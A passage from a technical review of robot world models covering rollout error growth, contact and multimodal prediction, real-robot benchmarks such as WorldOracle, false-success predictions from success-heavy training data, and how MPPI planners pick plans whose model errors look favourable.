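The factor L describes how far one step can spread two nearby states. If a glass stands still, a 1 mm error in its position stays 1 mm, so L is 1. If the glass balances on the edge of its base, a 1 mm difference can decide whether it falls over, and L is well above 1. Starting without error, the total after n steps is

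e(n) = d (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = d (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1),

or nd when L is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave an early bound of this kind for probabilistic models. *SJEPA* (2026) states the closed form, which also includes a term Lⁿe(0) for any error in the starting state. The table uses d = 0.1 mm, 200 steps and, for the starting error, the 4.5 mm of stereo depth error from the earlier example.

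| L | Total from new errors | What remains of a 4.5 mm starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.9 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 1 | 20 mm | 4.5 mm |
| 1.02 | 257 mm | 236 mm |

If each step amplifies the error by 2%, the total error is about 26 cm instead of 2 cm. The workspace in 3D World Simulator is 28 cm along its shortest side, so a prediction with that error would give almost no information about where the glass is.

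Real errors are usually smaller than the bound, because L changes from moment to moment and some errors cancel, but they can still grow quickly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that L above 1 is normal in manipulation with a lot of contact, although its main tests use simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. On a simulated humanoid, the squared error of one model trained on short predictions rose from 0.39 after one step to 28.5 after 16 steps and 49.5 after 100. It then levelled off, reaching 51.0 after 200 steps.

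One remedy is to feed predictions back less often. PointWorld predicts 200 steps in 20 passes, and Huang and colleagues found that it drifted less than versions that predicted one step at a time. Li and colleagues' model predicts the final state from the whole action sequence in one pass, and its error after 100 steps on the same humanoid was 5.8. They acknowledge that this avoids feeding predictions back but makes the prediction itself harder. A model that skips the intermediate states also can't show whether a robot's arm would hit someone's hand on the way.

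### Why contact is the hard part

In the earlier example, each finger has to press with about 4.3 newtons to hold the dry glass. With 4.4 newtons the glass rises with the gripper, and with 4.1 it slides out. At that threshold, an arbitrarily small difference in the starting state can change the glass's position by 20 cm a second later, so no useful value of L exists. The error bound is therefore weakest for predicting whether the glass will slip, which is the most important prediction in this task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also gives sharp discontinuities as a reason why long open-loop rollouts are brittle in contact-heavy tasks.

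Contact events are also brief, so they have little effect on an average score. *World Action Planner* (2026) notes that a video world model can be accurate almost everywhere and still predict one contact event that would not happen, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two actions. *DreamFAR* (2026) gives contact more influence by using the frames where contact begins or ends as the model's memory. It accumulated less visual error over long rollouts than other models trained on the same robot data.

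The training loss causes a further problem. Suppose the recordings contain many lifts that look the same to the model. In 60% of them the glass ends up 20 cm above the table, and in 40% it stays on the table. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the height h that minimises

0.6 (h − 20)² + 0.4 h².

The minimum is at h = 12 cm, the average of the two outcomes. The model therefore predicts a glass floating 8 cm below the gripper, which never happens. Its expected squared error is still only 96, compared with 160 for a model that always predicts a successful lift. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion et al., 2026) proves that such predictors average over the possible futures and may return one that is not valid.

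3D World Simulator probably has this problem, because it minimises squared error and returns one grid. It averages latent numbers, so the decoder might produce a blurred glass, a floating one or one of the two real outcomes. When two outcomes are far apart, PointWorld's Huber loss instead favours a prediction close to the more common one. The predicted scene is then realistic, but the predicted positions don't show a 40% chance of dropping the glass, and only a high value of s might still reveal it.

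### Models that sample several futures

The alternative is to predict a distribution and draw samples from it, so that some samples show the glass in the gripper and others show it on the table. *Grounded in Contact* (Kim, Shanthi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on picking up, putting down and two kinds of push. The models take a partial point cloud and a planned movement, and predict how the object's position and orientation will change. The simulated training data deliberately include failures, and about 40% of the picks don't lift the object.

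They compared five kinds of output:

- A deterministic model gives one outcome.
- A Gaussian model gives one bell-shaped distribution around a central outcome.
- A mixture model combines five bell-shaped distributions, which can sit on different outcomes.
- A tokenized model assigns probabilities to 512 typical shifts and, separately, to 512 typical rotations. It can therefore combine the shift from one outcome with the rotation from another.
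- A flow-matching model starts from a random pose and moves it in five small steps to a plausible outcome, so different starting poses can lead to different outcomes.

In one example, the robot grasps a hammer near its head and lifts it. The deterministic model predicted that the hammer would stay on the table. The Gaussian model's samples fell between the table and the lifted position, which would leave the hammer floating. The mixture and flow-matching models produced samples of both outcomes. Over the whole test set, the mixture, tokenized and flow-matching models predicted the kind of outcome better than the deterministic and Gaussian models on all four skills. Flow matching was the most accurate overall but slow to run.

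On a real robot, the deterministic model predicted success for 12 of the 15 picks it chose, and 7 succeeded. The models that predict a distribution, including the single Gaussian, all succeeded about twice as often. So part of the benefit comes from avoiding actions whose outcomes vary widely, which a model can do without separating those outcomes. On the real robot, every model had a low success rate at pushing objects and putting them down. In simulated tests of putting objects down, the models that predict a distribution left the object floating in 20% to 38% of their samples, compared with 5.5% of the deterministic model's predictions.

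A model can also use a generative method without producing several futures. PointCast trains with flow matching but runs it in a single step, and Ye and colleagues found that changing the random starting noise moved the output by only 2% to 17% of the model's error. An ordinary regression model was about equally accurate. This happens because training minimizes squared error and the starting noise contains no information about the outcome, so the best single step leads to the average of the possible outcomes. Developers who claim that a model covers several futures should therefore show how much its samples differ.

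The number of samples matters too. If the model correctly predicts a 10% chance of a dropped glass, all three samples in a set of three will miss it 73% of the time. If the chance is 1%, even 100 samples will all miss it 37% of the time. *SPT-Flow* (2026) shows three sampled trajectories in its main example, and tests only in a synthetic setting whether its samples recover the known outcomes. Porcher and colleagues also measure coverage on a synthetic problem, with shapes that bounce unpredictably off walls, because they can list every possible future there, which nobody can do for a real table.

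Sampled predictions reflect only the kinds of variation in the training data. Kim and colleagues kept each object's friction and mass fixed in their simulation, so their model has no basis for predicting a wider range of outcomes for a wet glass than for a dry one.

### What explicit geometry secures

3D World Simulator draws every camera view from the same predicted scene, so each object has the same 3D position in every view. The video models in the ALOHA comparison produced inconsistent views. A 3D prediction also contains distances that a planner or safety filter can check directly. Lin and colleagues warn that a path that looks reasonable in a flat image can lead to a collision or near miss in 3D.

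Explicit 3D is therefore probably the better basis for checking collisions. However, the distances it gives are between predicted surfaces, and the poor results of the particle models show that these distances can be less accurate than those from a video model with added depth.

Geometry alone doesn't determine force. An uncracked stiff glass has almost the same shape under a grip of 5 newtons as under one of 50. 3D World Simulator's predicted touch readings help estimate force, and their average error of 0.081 was the lowest of the seven models compared, with the next best at 0.128. That error is on the scale of the sensor signal, so it would have to be converted to newtons to compare it with the force that would crack a glass. Geometry doesn't determine mass either, since a full opaque cup and an empty one can have identical surfaces.

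Breakage is harder still for models that track points. PointWorld moves the points that were visible at the start, so it has none for the new edges of a shard or for water that the cameras didn't detect. PointCast's training includes a term that keeps each point at its original distance from its six nearest neighbours. This makes the model's predictions for cabinets more accurate, but it also discourages the model from predicting that anything will break. A voxel model can create new surfaces, although none of 3D World Simulator's six ALOHA tasks involves breaking anything. A video model can draw shards and spills if its training videos contain them, but *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cautions that visually plausible predictions may still be wrong about contact and how secure a grip is.

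Some models now predict forces directly. *ForceWAM* (2026) generates future contact forces and wrist-camera images together. It learns these from successful demonstrations and models the robot's actions separately, so it predicts the forces that occur when a task goes well, not the forces that a particular grip proposed by a planner would produce.

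## How well predictions match what real robots do

Paired executions are the most direct check on a world model. A real robot carries out a series of actions, the model predicts the result from the same starting scene and actions, and researchers compare the prediction with the recording. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind, built from 335 episodes, and tested seven models on it.

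### Replaying real actions in the model

People operated a two-armed robot in 175 of the episodes, using an AgiBot G2 in 100 and a YAM in 75. In another 100, people did the tasks with their own hands, and in the remaining 60 a policy controlled the G2. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening or closing drawers. The human-operated episodes each last about two minutes and contain several attempts. About 40% of these attempts fail. The researchers deliberately included this many failures because a model that always predicts success would look accurate if tested only on successes. Each model receives the first image and the recorded actions, then runs open loop to the end of the episode.

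Four scores, each from 0 to 100, compare the predicted video with the real one:

- Physical state correctness concerns the result of each attempt. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that can read images, writes short statements about the real image at the end of the attempt, such as which plate holds the orange. It then judges whether each statement is true of the predicted image. The score is the share of true statements, averaged over attempts and episodes.
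- Interaction spatial alignment concerns position. Software marks the arms and the handled objects in the real frames and looks for matching features in the predicted frames. A typical shift of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, a shift of 150 pixels scores zero, and doubtful matches lower the score.
- Key interaction area fidelity compares the appearance of the same regions and ignores the background.
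- Multi-view action coherence repeats the alignment check for the robot's arms in three camera views. It applies only to models that predict all three.

To check the scores, the researchers showed 119 people 128 pairs of predictions, together with the real recordings. People preferred the higher-scoring prediction in 88.1% to 93.2% of comparisons, depending on which score was used. The scores therefore rank predictions well, but the result doesn't show how high a score must be for a prediction to be reliable.

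Physical state correctness is the most relevant score for safety, but a score of 60 doesn't mean that the model predicted 60% of attempts correctly. Many statements describe objects that the robot never touched, so a model that left the scene unchanged would still earn points. GPT-5.5 also leaves out anything that isn't clearly visible, such as a fruit mostly hidden by the gripper. Showing a failed grasp as a success lowers the score as much as showing a success as a failure, although the first error is usually more dangerous.

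The judge, GPT-5.5, is also lenient. In 40 cases, the researchers replaced an image with one from the end of the previous attempt and tested only statements that had newly become true. The score fell by 67.9% on average, so GPT-5.5 still accepted about a third of the statements, although some of them may also have been true of the older image.

### Results over 30 seconds and two minutes

Five of the models ran on the human-operated G2 episodes. The averages in the table cover the first three scores, because only two of the five models predict several views.

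| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, first 30 s | Alignment, full episode | Average, first 30 s | Average, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.54 | 60.26 | 81.40 | 73.49 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.12 | 33.43 | 67.41 | 25.26 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 53.32 | 37.97 | 53.96 | 18.10 | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.15 | 38.31 | 57.08 | 29.44 | 49.59 | 30.40 |
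| IRASim | 55.64 | 42.06 | 53.96 | 37.60 | 49.20 | 35.04 |

Every model's predictions get worse over the course of a rollout, as the analysis of rollout errors would suggest. Cosmos 3 has the second-best average over the first 30 seconds, 53.99, but the worst over full episodes, 26.60. A short test would therefore be a poor way to choose a model for long rollouts. A robot that plans a second or two ahead needs much shorter predictions, but the shortest period Duan and colleagues report is 10 seconds, over which GE-Sim 2.0 averages 86.1. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how accurate the models are over a typical planning horizon.

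Over full episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scores 73.49 for alignment and 60.26 for the correct outcome, but the two scales differ, so the size of this gap means little by itself. In one drawer episode, a prediction scored 80.8 for alignment around the end of an attempt but zero for the outcome. The predicted arm moved almost correctly, but the drawer stayed open, whereas the real robot had closed it. On the 60 episodes controlled by a policy, IRASim scored 62.2 for outcomes and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0, a difference within the margin of error. GE-Sim 2.0 had much better alignment, at 78.7 against 51.6, but this clearly didn't produce better predictions of what happened.

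GE-Sim 2.0 may do well because it receives each gripper's planned path drawn onto every camera image, and because its developers pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, which resembles the G2. On the YAM robot, its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrinks from 19.9 points to 6.8. Over full episodes on YAM, Cosmos 3 predicts outcomes better, scoring 62.85 against GE-Sim 2.0's 49.37. Model size doesn't explain the ranking, since GE-Sim 2.0 has 2 billion parameters and Cosmos 3 has 16 billion. *MiraBench*, which covers 12 model configurations, also found that larger models don't reliably follow actions better.

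### Arms are easier to predict than objects

Duan and colleagues also split the alignment score into separate scores for arms and objects. Over the first 30 seconds of the human-operated G2 episodes, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arms and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Arms scored higher than objects for every model, on both robots and with human hands. This is expected, because the commanded action almost completely determines the arm's path, whereas an object's path depends on contact.

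Part of the gap could come from the measurement, since a small fruit has fewer features to match than an arm. However, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found the same pattern with a different method. They used a simulator as the reference, so they knew exactly where each point on an object went. They then compared each model's error with that of a frozen copy of the first frame. On objects, the best of five pretrained models had an error only 10.4% smaller than the frozen frame's, and two models had larger errors than the frozen frame. Cosmos 3 Nano, the version that Duan and colleagues tested, had a 38% smaller error than the frozen frame on the gripper but only a 3% smaller error on objects. These models were not trained in that simulator, which probably made their task harder.

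For planning, the model also has to predict how the results of two actions differ. Zhao and colleagues took 100 pairs of recordings that began with the same image and continued with different actions. They subtracted one predicted video from the other and compared the result with the difference between the real recordings. The pretrained Cosmos 3 Nano's error was 21% larger than the error from simply repeating the starting image, which predicts no difference. A planner using this model to choose between two grasps could easily pick the wrong one.

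Models often produce false successes, predicting that an attempt succeeds when the real robot fails. In one WorldOracle episode, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows the gripper holding it.

### What the results imply for 3D models

All seven models that Duan and colleagues tested predict video, and none keeps an explicit 3D scene. Their scores therefore don't measure the accuracy of PointWorld or 3D World Simulator. The comparison on the ALOHA robot described earlier included both, but it measured distances between surfaces, so it doesn't show how often either model predicts a firm grasp when the real grasp fails.

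Explicit 3D should make the arm's motion easier to predict, because a model like PointWorld doesn't have to learn how a command moves the gripper across an image. It also removes an ambiguity in the alignment score, because 30 pixels can cover a larger distance far from the camera than near it.

There is less reason to expect 3D models to have an advantage with objects. A 3D model still has to learn from data whether a grip will hold, and PointWorld's real recordings come from DROID, which Zhao and colleagues cite as an example of data that is mostly successful demonstrations. A 3D model trained on such data could easily predict false successes too, with the glass in a precise but wrong position. This is an inference from the training data and needs a direct test. A model that can render its predicted scene from the robot's camera positions could take the WorldOracle test unchanged. For safety,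 the test would be better if it compared positions in centimetres and reported false successes separately.

### Benchmarks with other references

Other benchmarks also claim to test whether a model matches reality, but they compare it with different things.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced WMBench, which uses a real robot as its reference. It has 2,989 paired trajectories from eight tasks, about half from human operators and half from policies. In the main test, a policy starts from a real first image and then reacts to the images that the world model predicts. Its actions can therefore drift from those in the real run, so a wrong outcome may come from the model, from the policy's reaction to a small error, or from both. This is close to how developers would use the model to test a policy, but it tests the model's physics less exactly than replaying fixed actions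 would.

People score each complete WMBench run from 0 to 3. A correct outcome earns 3 if the video is accurate and 2 if it is flawed. A wrong outcome earns 1 if the video is stable and 0 if it is distorted. Scoring the stable video higher is questionable for safety, because a convincing video of a grasp that never happened is harder to recognise as wrong than a distorted one. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 short rollout segments, which they joined into longer runs, and found that following actions accurately over a long period matters more for judging policies than realistic images do.

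*RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator as the reference. The model receives an image and a task description, and generates a video of a human hand or robot arm doing the task. Software estimates the movements in the video and runs them on a simulated robot, in some cases in a copy of a real scene. The run succeeds if the robot passes a check at each stage and completes the task. This can expose videos that wrongly show success, because movements that only appear to grasp an object will fail in the simulator. Models succeed less often on long tasks and with soft objects, and common faults include misjudged positions, unstable contact and impossible deformations. Training on manipulation data reduces these faults but doesn't remove them. The model never receives a robot action, so the benchmark can't show whether it predicts the consequences of a bad action. The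 software's errors in estimating movements also count against the model.

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Shang, Tang and colleagues tested 12 models with two simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and with two tasks on a real AgileX robot, pouring water and wiping a table. They found similar trends in simulation and reality, but also a substantial gap in how useful the models were on the real robot. The benchmark also has models predict how the surface of a touch sensor deforms, for example while a robot inserts an HDMI plug. It scores the quality of the predicted touch images and checks whether the predictions help a robot complete the task. All the touch tests take place in a third simulator, UniVTAC, so they don't show whether a model can predict the readings of a real, worn sensor pad.

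Reka's *WorldModelGym* measures how much performance a fixed policy keeps when it sees predictions instead of the actual environment. The policy first runs normally and earns an average reward R₁. It then runs again with only the world model's predicted images as input, while its actions still take effect in the actual environment, and earns R₂. The score is

R₂ / R₁.

If a policy earns 100 points normally and 60 when given predicted images, the score is 0.6. The model receives the true observations again at fixed intervals so that chance events don't make an accurate model look wrong. The method is appealing because it measures how errors affect decisions, but the "real" environment is always a simulator or a game. The 125 tasks include 49 Atari games and 50 simulated manipulation tasks.

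| Benchmark | Reference | What drives the model |
|---|---|---|
| WorldOracle | Real robots and human hands | Recorded actions |
| WMBench | Real robot | A policy that reacts to predicted images |
| RoboWM-Bench | Simulator | An image and a task description |
| WorldArena 2.0 | Simulators, with two tasks on a real robot | Depends on the test |
| WorldModelGym | Simulators and games | A policy that reacts to predicted images |

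WorldOracle gives the strongest evidence about physical prediction because it holds the actions fixed and compares the predicted result with the real one. WMBench is more informative for developers who want to test policies in a model. Neither shows in detail whether policies fail in a model for the right reasons. WorldFailBench tested this with seven models, and all of them matched the reference only weakly on which policies fail at which stage of a task.

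### Do successful demonstrations cause false successes?

The usual explanation for false successes is that models learn mostly from successful demonstrations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets as heavily biased towards success, with few failures or movements that miss their target.

Xu and colleagues show how such data could have this effect. Suppose the recordings contain only one action a = π(x) for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a), there is another predictor,

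h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. If every recorded reach towards a glass ends with the glass in the gripper, a model can learn that a gripper near a glass means a successful grasp. The proof shows that the data permit such a model, but not that training will produce one.

WorldOracle doesn't show how much training on failed or poor attempts helps models predict outcomes. About 20% of the attempts in its G2 training set are failed or poor, so that models can learn what bad actions do. The models still made large errors on outcomes, but Duan and colleagues didn't train a version without those attempts for comparison.

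*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of training data for a video model. In its system, a vision-language model proposes tasks such as pushing or stacking an object, and a robot policy attempts them for up to eight hours without supervision. Changes in the wording of the instructions vary the policy's behaviour, which produces many missed grasps, slips and collisions. The researchers trained the same video model separately on six hours of this robot play, six hours of human demonstrations and six hours of undirected play by a human operator, then tested each version on more than 500 real clips. The table gives the error in LPIPS, the measure of visible difference introduced earlier (lower is better).

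| Event in the clip | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

Training on robot play made almost no difference to the model's error on successful clips, but lowered it by about 18% on missed grasps and 14% on collisions. False success was the most common fault of the models trained on human data. Training a policy inside the robot-play model raised its success on the real robot by up to 65%, whereas a policy trained inside the demonstration model began to exploit failures that the model had missed.

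This pattern fits the explanation, but robot play differs from demonstrations in more than how often it includes failures. Robot policies produced both the play and the test clips, so the model may have benefited from seeing similar styles of movement. The results for human play support this suspicion, since it helped only slightly with slips and slides and gave the worst results when the researchers used the models to evaluate policies. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt if it doesn't resemble what policies do.

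The cup experiment of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to isolating the cause. In the first of its two evaluations, all 15 failing sequences still looked like successes in the model's predictions after 24 successful recordings with a tilted wrist were added to the extra training. When the researchers also added 90 verified failures, only 6 did. The model trained with failures and the one trained only on successful demonstrations had the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. However, the failures added more new recordings than the tilted-wrist successes, so the amount of data may have contributed. Three people outside the team also judged the videos without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of 15 predictions from the model before this extra training and in none of 15 from the model trained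 with failures.

Zhao and colleagues controlled the mix of data more tightly, though only in simulation. They trained one version of Cosmos 3 Nano only on recordings in which the robot held an object successfully. For a second version, half of the recordings showed a closed gripper touching an object without securing it. Compared with the first version, the second version's error on objects was 18% lower in these failed contacts and about 3% higher during successful holding. Training on successes alone cut the average error on objects from 9.07 to 7.70 pixels, and training that included failures cut it to 7.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the new setting, while the smaller gain from adding failures was concentrated in failed contacts.

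These experiments are good evidence that a lack of failures in the training data causes some false successes, at least in the models tested, but it isn't the only cause. Some false successes remained on the real arm after training with failures, and Xu and colleagues found no evidence that training on failures with a cup helped with a cube. In the simulated tests, DreamDojo's error on objects rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels after training on data with many failures, even though its images improved. An ordinary training loss also gives little weight to contact, which probably contributes. When Zhao and colleagues added losses for contact regions and surface movement, Cosmos 3 Nano's error on objects fell by a further 4.4%.

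The kind of failure used in training may matter as well. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from altered demonstrations with 140 that a policy produced itself, keeping the successful recordings and training steps the same. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model's values for successful actions averaged 0.124 higher than for failing ones, compared with 0.014 after training on the policy's failures. An altered demonstration shares its first actions with a success, so the model can learn which change made the difference. But the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which probably favoured the model trained on that kind of failure.

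A developer also has to check that the model doesn't predict failure too often. On one group of long simulated tasks, the model that Xu and colleagues had trained with failures predicted success for only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones. Even on the tasks where training with failures worked best, the rate of false alarms on successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%. A robot that used such predictions to decide which actions to block would block many safe ones, so the rate of false successes is meaningful only together with the rate of false alarms.

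Failure data is hard to collect for the glass of water, because real failures break glasses and a plastic substitute has a different weight, friction and breaking point. Simulated failures are easy to generate, but a model trained on them learns how contact works in the simulator, which may differ from real contact. Zhao and colleagues tested their model on real videos of failures, but they measured only image quality on those videos, so they didn't show that it predicts real slips more accurately.

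### Force, injury, damage and rare events

None of these benchmarks measures contact force in newtons. WorldOracle's scores all come from camera images, which don't show how hard a gripper presses. WorldArena 2.0 comes closest with its simulated touch images, but a predicted touch image can look similar to the correct one and still correspond to a different force.

The benchmarks don't measure injury. In WorldOracle's robot tasks, no person reaches into the workspace, and in its human-hand episodes the hand does the task itself. A model could score 100 without ever predicting how a person moves near a robot. The scores also don't reflect the speed and force of a collision or the part of the body that would be struck, all of which affect how serious an injury is.

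WorldOracle records some events that could cause damage, including dropped cups and spilled water. But it gives a statement about a puddle no more weight than a statement about a cup in the wrong place. GPT-5.5 also has instructions to ignore small drops and faint wet patches, so a few drops on a laptop would not affect the score. None of the four tasks includes breakage as an outcome.

The test sets are too small to include most rare events. If something happens in one episode out of 10,000, the chance that it appears at all in 335 episodes is about 3%. The 40% failure rate doesn't solve this, because the failures are common ones that the researchers chose to include. Even when a serious event is present, averaging can hide it. If GE-Sim 2.0 went from completely right to completely wrong about the outcomes in one of the 100 human-operated G2 episodes, its score would fall by one point, which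 is less than the score's 2.8-point margin of error.

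## How a robot chooses actions with an uncertain model

A planner uses the world model to compare actions that the robot has not yet taken. Most planners follow a scheme called model predictive control: the robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the start of the plan, then plans again from new sensor readings. For the glass of water, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The cameras and encoder produce the current scene.
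2. The planner proposes several hundred sequences of gripper movements, usually by adding random changes to its best plan so far.
3. The world model computes a rollout for each sequence.
4. A cost function scores each rollout. It might add up the distance between the glass and its target, a penalty for tilting the glass and a penalty for passing near the person's hand.
5. The robot executes the first part of the best plan and returns to step 1.

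The planner avoids only what the cost function penalises. If the function has no term for the person's hand, a path through the hand gets no added penalty, even when the model predicts the collision correctly.

### How MPPI combines candidate plans

3D World Simulator and PointWorld were both tested with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidates instead of picking one winner. If Jᵢ is the cost of candidate i, its weight is

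wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/β).

The new plan is the average of all the candidates, using these weights. The temperature β sets how much more weight low-cost plans get. PointWorld uses β = 0.05. At that value, three plans with costs of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 get weights of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The planner then samples new candidates around the average and repeats the process.

Averaging good plans can produce an unsafe one. If half the plans pass to the left of the glass and half to the right, their average can go straight into it. Running the averaged plan through the model before executing it should reveal the collision, provided the model predicts it.

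### Planning results on real robots

For each PointWorld plan, the planner runs 20 rounds of refinement, sampling 256 candidates in each round and updating their average. The resulting 5,120 rollouts each simulate three seconds, and the whole process takes a few seconds to compute. Huang and colleagues then ran each plan to the end without replanning, so their tests don't cover the return to step 1.

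Huang and colleagues tested eight tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten starting arrangements for each. A summary of their paper gives success rates for six of the tasks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from ten trials.

| Task | Successes in 10 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 9 | 55–100% |
| Folding a scarf | 8 | 44–97% |
| Pushing a tissue box | 7 | 35–93% |
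| Sweeping with a broom | 6 | 26–88% |
| Sweeping with a duster | 6 | 26–88% |
| Opening a microwave | 3 | 7–65% |

These are good results for a model that had no demonstrations of the tasks and used a single image with depth, but a robot near a person would need to be far more reliable. Even nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of 40%.

The tests are also easier than fetching a glass. In the scarf, broom and duster tasks, the gripper already held the object at the start. A person marked the object and its target position on a screen. Huang and colleagues also screened the plans and counted any they considered unsafe to run as failed trials, so the success rates don't separate dangerous plans from harmless failures.

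The cost function in these tests included the distance between the marked points and their targets, the length of the arm's path, whether the arm could reach each position, and how close the gripper was to the object. It had no term for collisions with people or for contact force.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the training data affected how the plans failed. Models trained only on real recordings often predicted that an object would stay still after the gripper touched it, so a planner using such a model could treat brushing against a glass as harmless. Models trained only in simulation often predicted that the background would move with the object. Training on both kinds of data gave the most balanced behaviour, although the researchers did not measure this systematically.

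*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* reports planning with the version of 3D World Simulator trained on Deform360. The planner came from PGND, the particle model introduced in *Particle-Grid Neural Dynamics for Learning Deformable Object Models from RGB-D Videos* (2025). It controlled one ALOHA arm, which was absent from the training data, and handled four new objects: cloth, rope, foam and a sloth, presumably a soft toy. The paper reports that planning worked without further training. None of the four objects is likely to break, and the rollouts can't show the arm hitting a person because this version of the model predicts only the object.

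Other 3D models have been used for closed-loop planning, which takes in new sensor readings as the robot acts. *3D Point World Models* (Peri, 2026) reports both closed-loop and open-loop planning, and rollouts that stay reliable for 100 to 300 steps or more. Evidence from the wider field is still limited. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by World Labs, which develops 3D world models, notes that almost all recent robot demonstrations used constrained laboratory setups, few objects and short tasks.

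### Why planning finds the model's errors

The earlier fast-swing example showed that a planner can choose a plan because the model is wrong about it. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good and that the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and the table gives the expected error of that estimate.

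| Number of equally good plans | Expected error of the chosen plan's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |

Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans that would all actually pass 2 cm from a person's hand, and the error in predicted clearance has a standard deviation σ of 1 cm. The plan with the largest predicted clearance will appear to leave about 5.2 cm. A rule that rejects any plan with less than 5 cm of predicted clearance would wrongly accept a random plan about once in 740 cases, but the chance that it accepts at least one of the 1,000 is 74%. A faster computer that checks 10,000 plans raises that chance without improving any of the plans.

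Real plans differ in quality, which helps. If their true merits are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the expected error of the chosen plan's estimate is

m σ² / √(σ² + τ²),

where m is 3.2 for 1,000 plans. When τ equals σ, this comes to 2.3σ. When τ is three times σ, it falls to about 1σ, because the best-looking plan is then usually a good one. Similar plans also tend to share errors, so 1,000 variations on one movement behave like a smaller number of independent plans.

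Other features of real planners and models make the problem worse. A false success makes a plan look much better than it is, and a normal distribution rarely produces errors that large. MPPI also samples each new round of candidates around the plans that scored well before, so over several rounds it can move towards a region where the model is too optimistic. MPPI's averaging offsets the problem a little. In the example of equally good plans, the weighted average error is about σ²/β as long as the temperature β isn't much smaller than σ. A higher temperature therefore reduces the effect of lucky errors, but it also gives more weight to bad plans.

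A planner can also exploit a model's mistakes about cause and effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that PointWorld learns correlations, and that its data mixes the effects of the robot's actions with the movements of other agents. If people in the recordings usually pulled their hands away from an approaching robot arm, a model could learn that approaching a hand makes it move. A planner could then choose a path through the hand because the model predicts that the hand will move out of the way.

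### What frequent sensing can repair

New sensor readings limit how far errors build up. In the earlier example with 2% amplification per step, errors added during the rollout reached 257 mm after 200 steps. If the robot senses again every 10 steps, they reach only about 1.1 mm before the next reading. A 4.5 mm depth error at the start of each interval grows to about 5.5 mm, so most of the error then comes from the sensors.

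Sensing again also reveals many cases where the model wrongly predicted success. If the model predicts a firm grasp but the next image shows the glass still on the table, the robot can try again. This works because a missed grasp usually leaves the scene mostly unchanged.

A broken glass cannot be repaired by replanning. A glass that slips from a height of 20 cm hits the table after

√(2 × 0.2 / 9.8) ≈ 0.2 seconds.

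One batch of PointWorld predictions takes about half that time, and a complete plan takes several seconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that replanning could run in real time if each plan started from the previous one, but did not test this. Even if replanning were instant, the arm would still need time to move under the falling glass.

Some errors also stay invisible until the damage starts. If the model overestimates the friction of a wet glass, each new image shows the glass still in the gripper until it slips. In every cycle, the planner chooses among predictions that are too optimistic because they all share this error. Developers can reduce the risk by having the arm lift the glass a centimetre before carrying it. If the glass slips then, it falls from a height that would probably do no harm.

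### World action models and their own forecasts

World action models replace some or all of this search with a network that produces actions directly. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes four ways to build one:

- The model generates a video of the desired future, and a separate module works out the actions that would produce it.
- A policy takes internal features from a video predictor as its input.
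- One network generates the future video and the actions together.
- The network predicts the future only as an extra exercise during training.

*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) places NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 in this line of work. It also notes that several recent models skip the predicted video in operation because generating it takes a lot of computation. Those models provide no forecast to check. Other models still use their predictions to search for actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of Cosmos Policy, which evaluates candidate actions by their predicted outcomes, and warns that such searches add delay and expose the robot to model errors.

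When a model forecasts the result of an action it proposes, a forecast of success is weak evidence that the action is safe. If the model generates the video before the actions, the video is a goal, so it would show a glass arriving intact whether or not the actions can achieve that. If one network generates both, it has learned to produce pairs of actions and scenes that occur together in the recordings. If most recordings end in success, the network will forecast success for most actions, even failing ones, as in the earlier results for Cosmos Policy.

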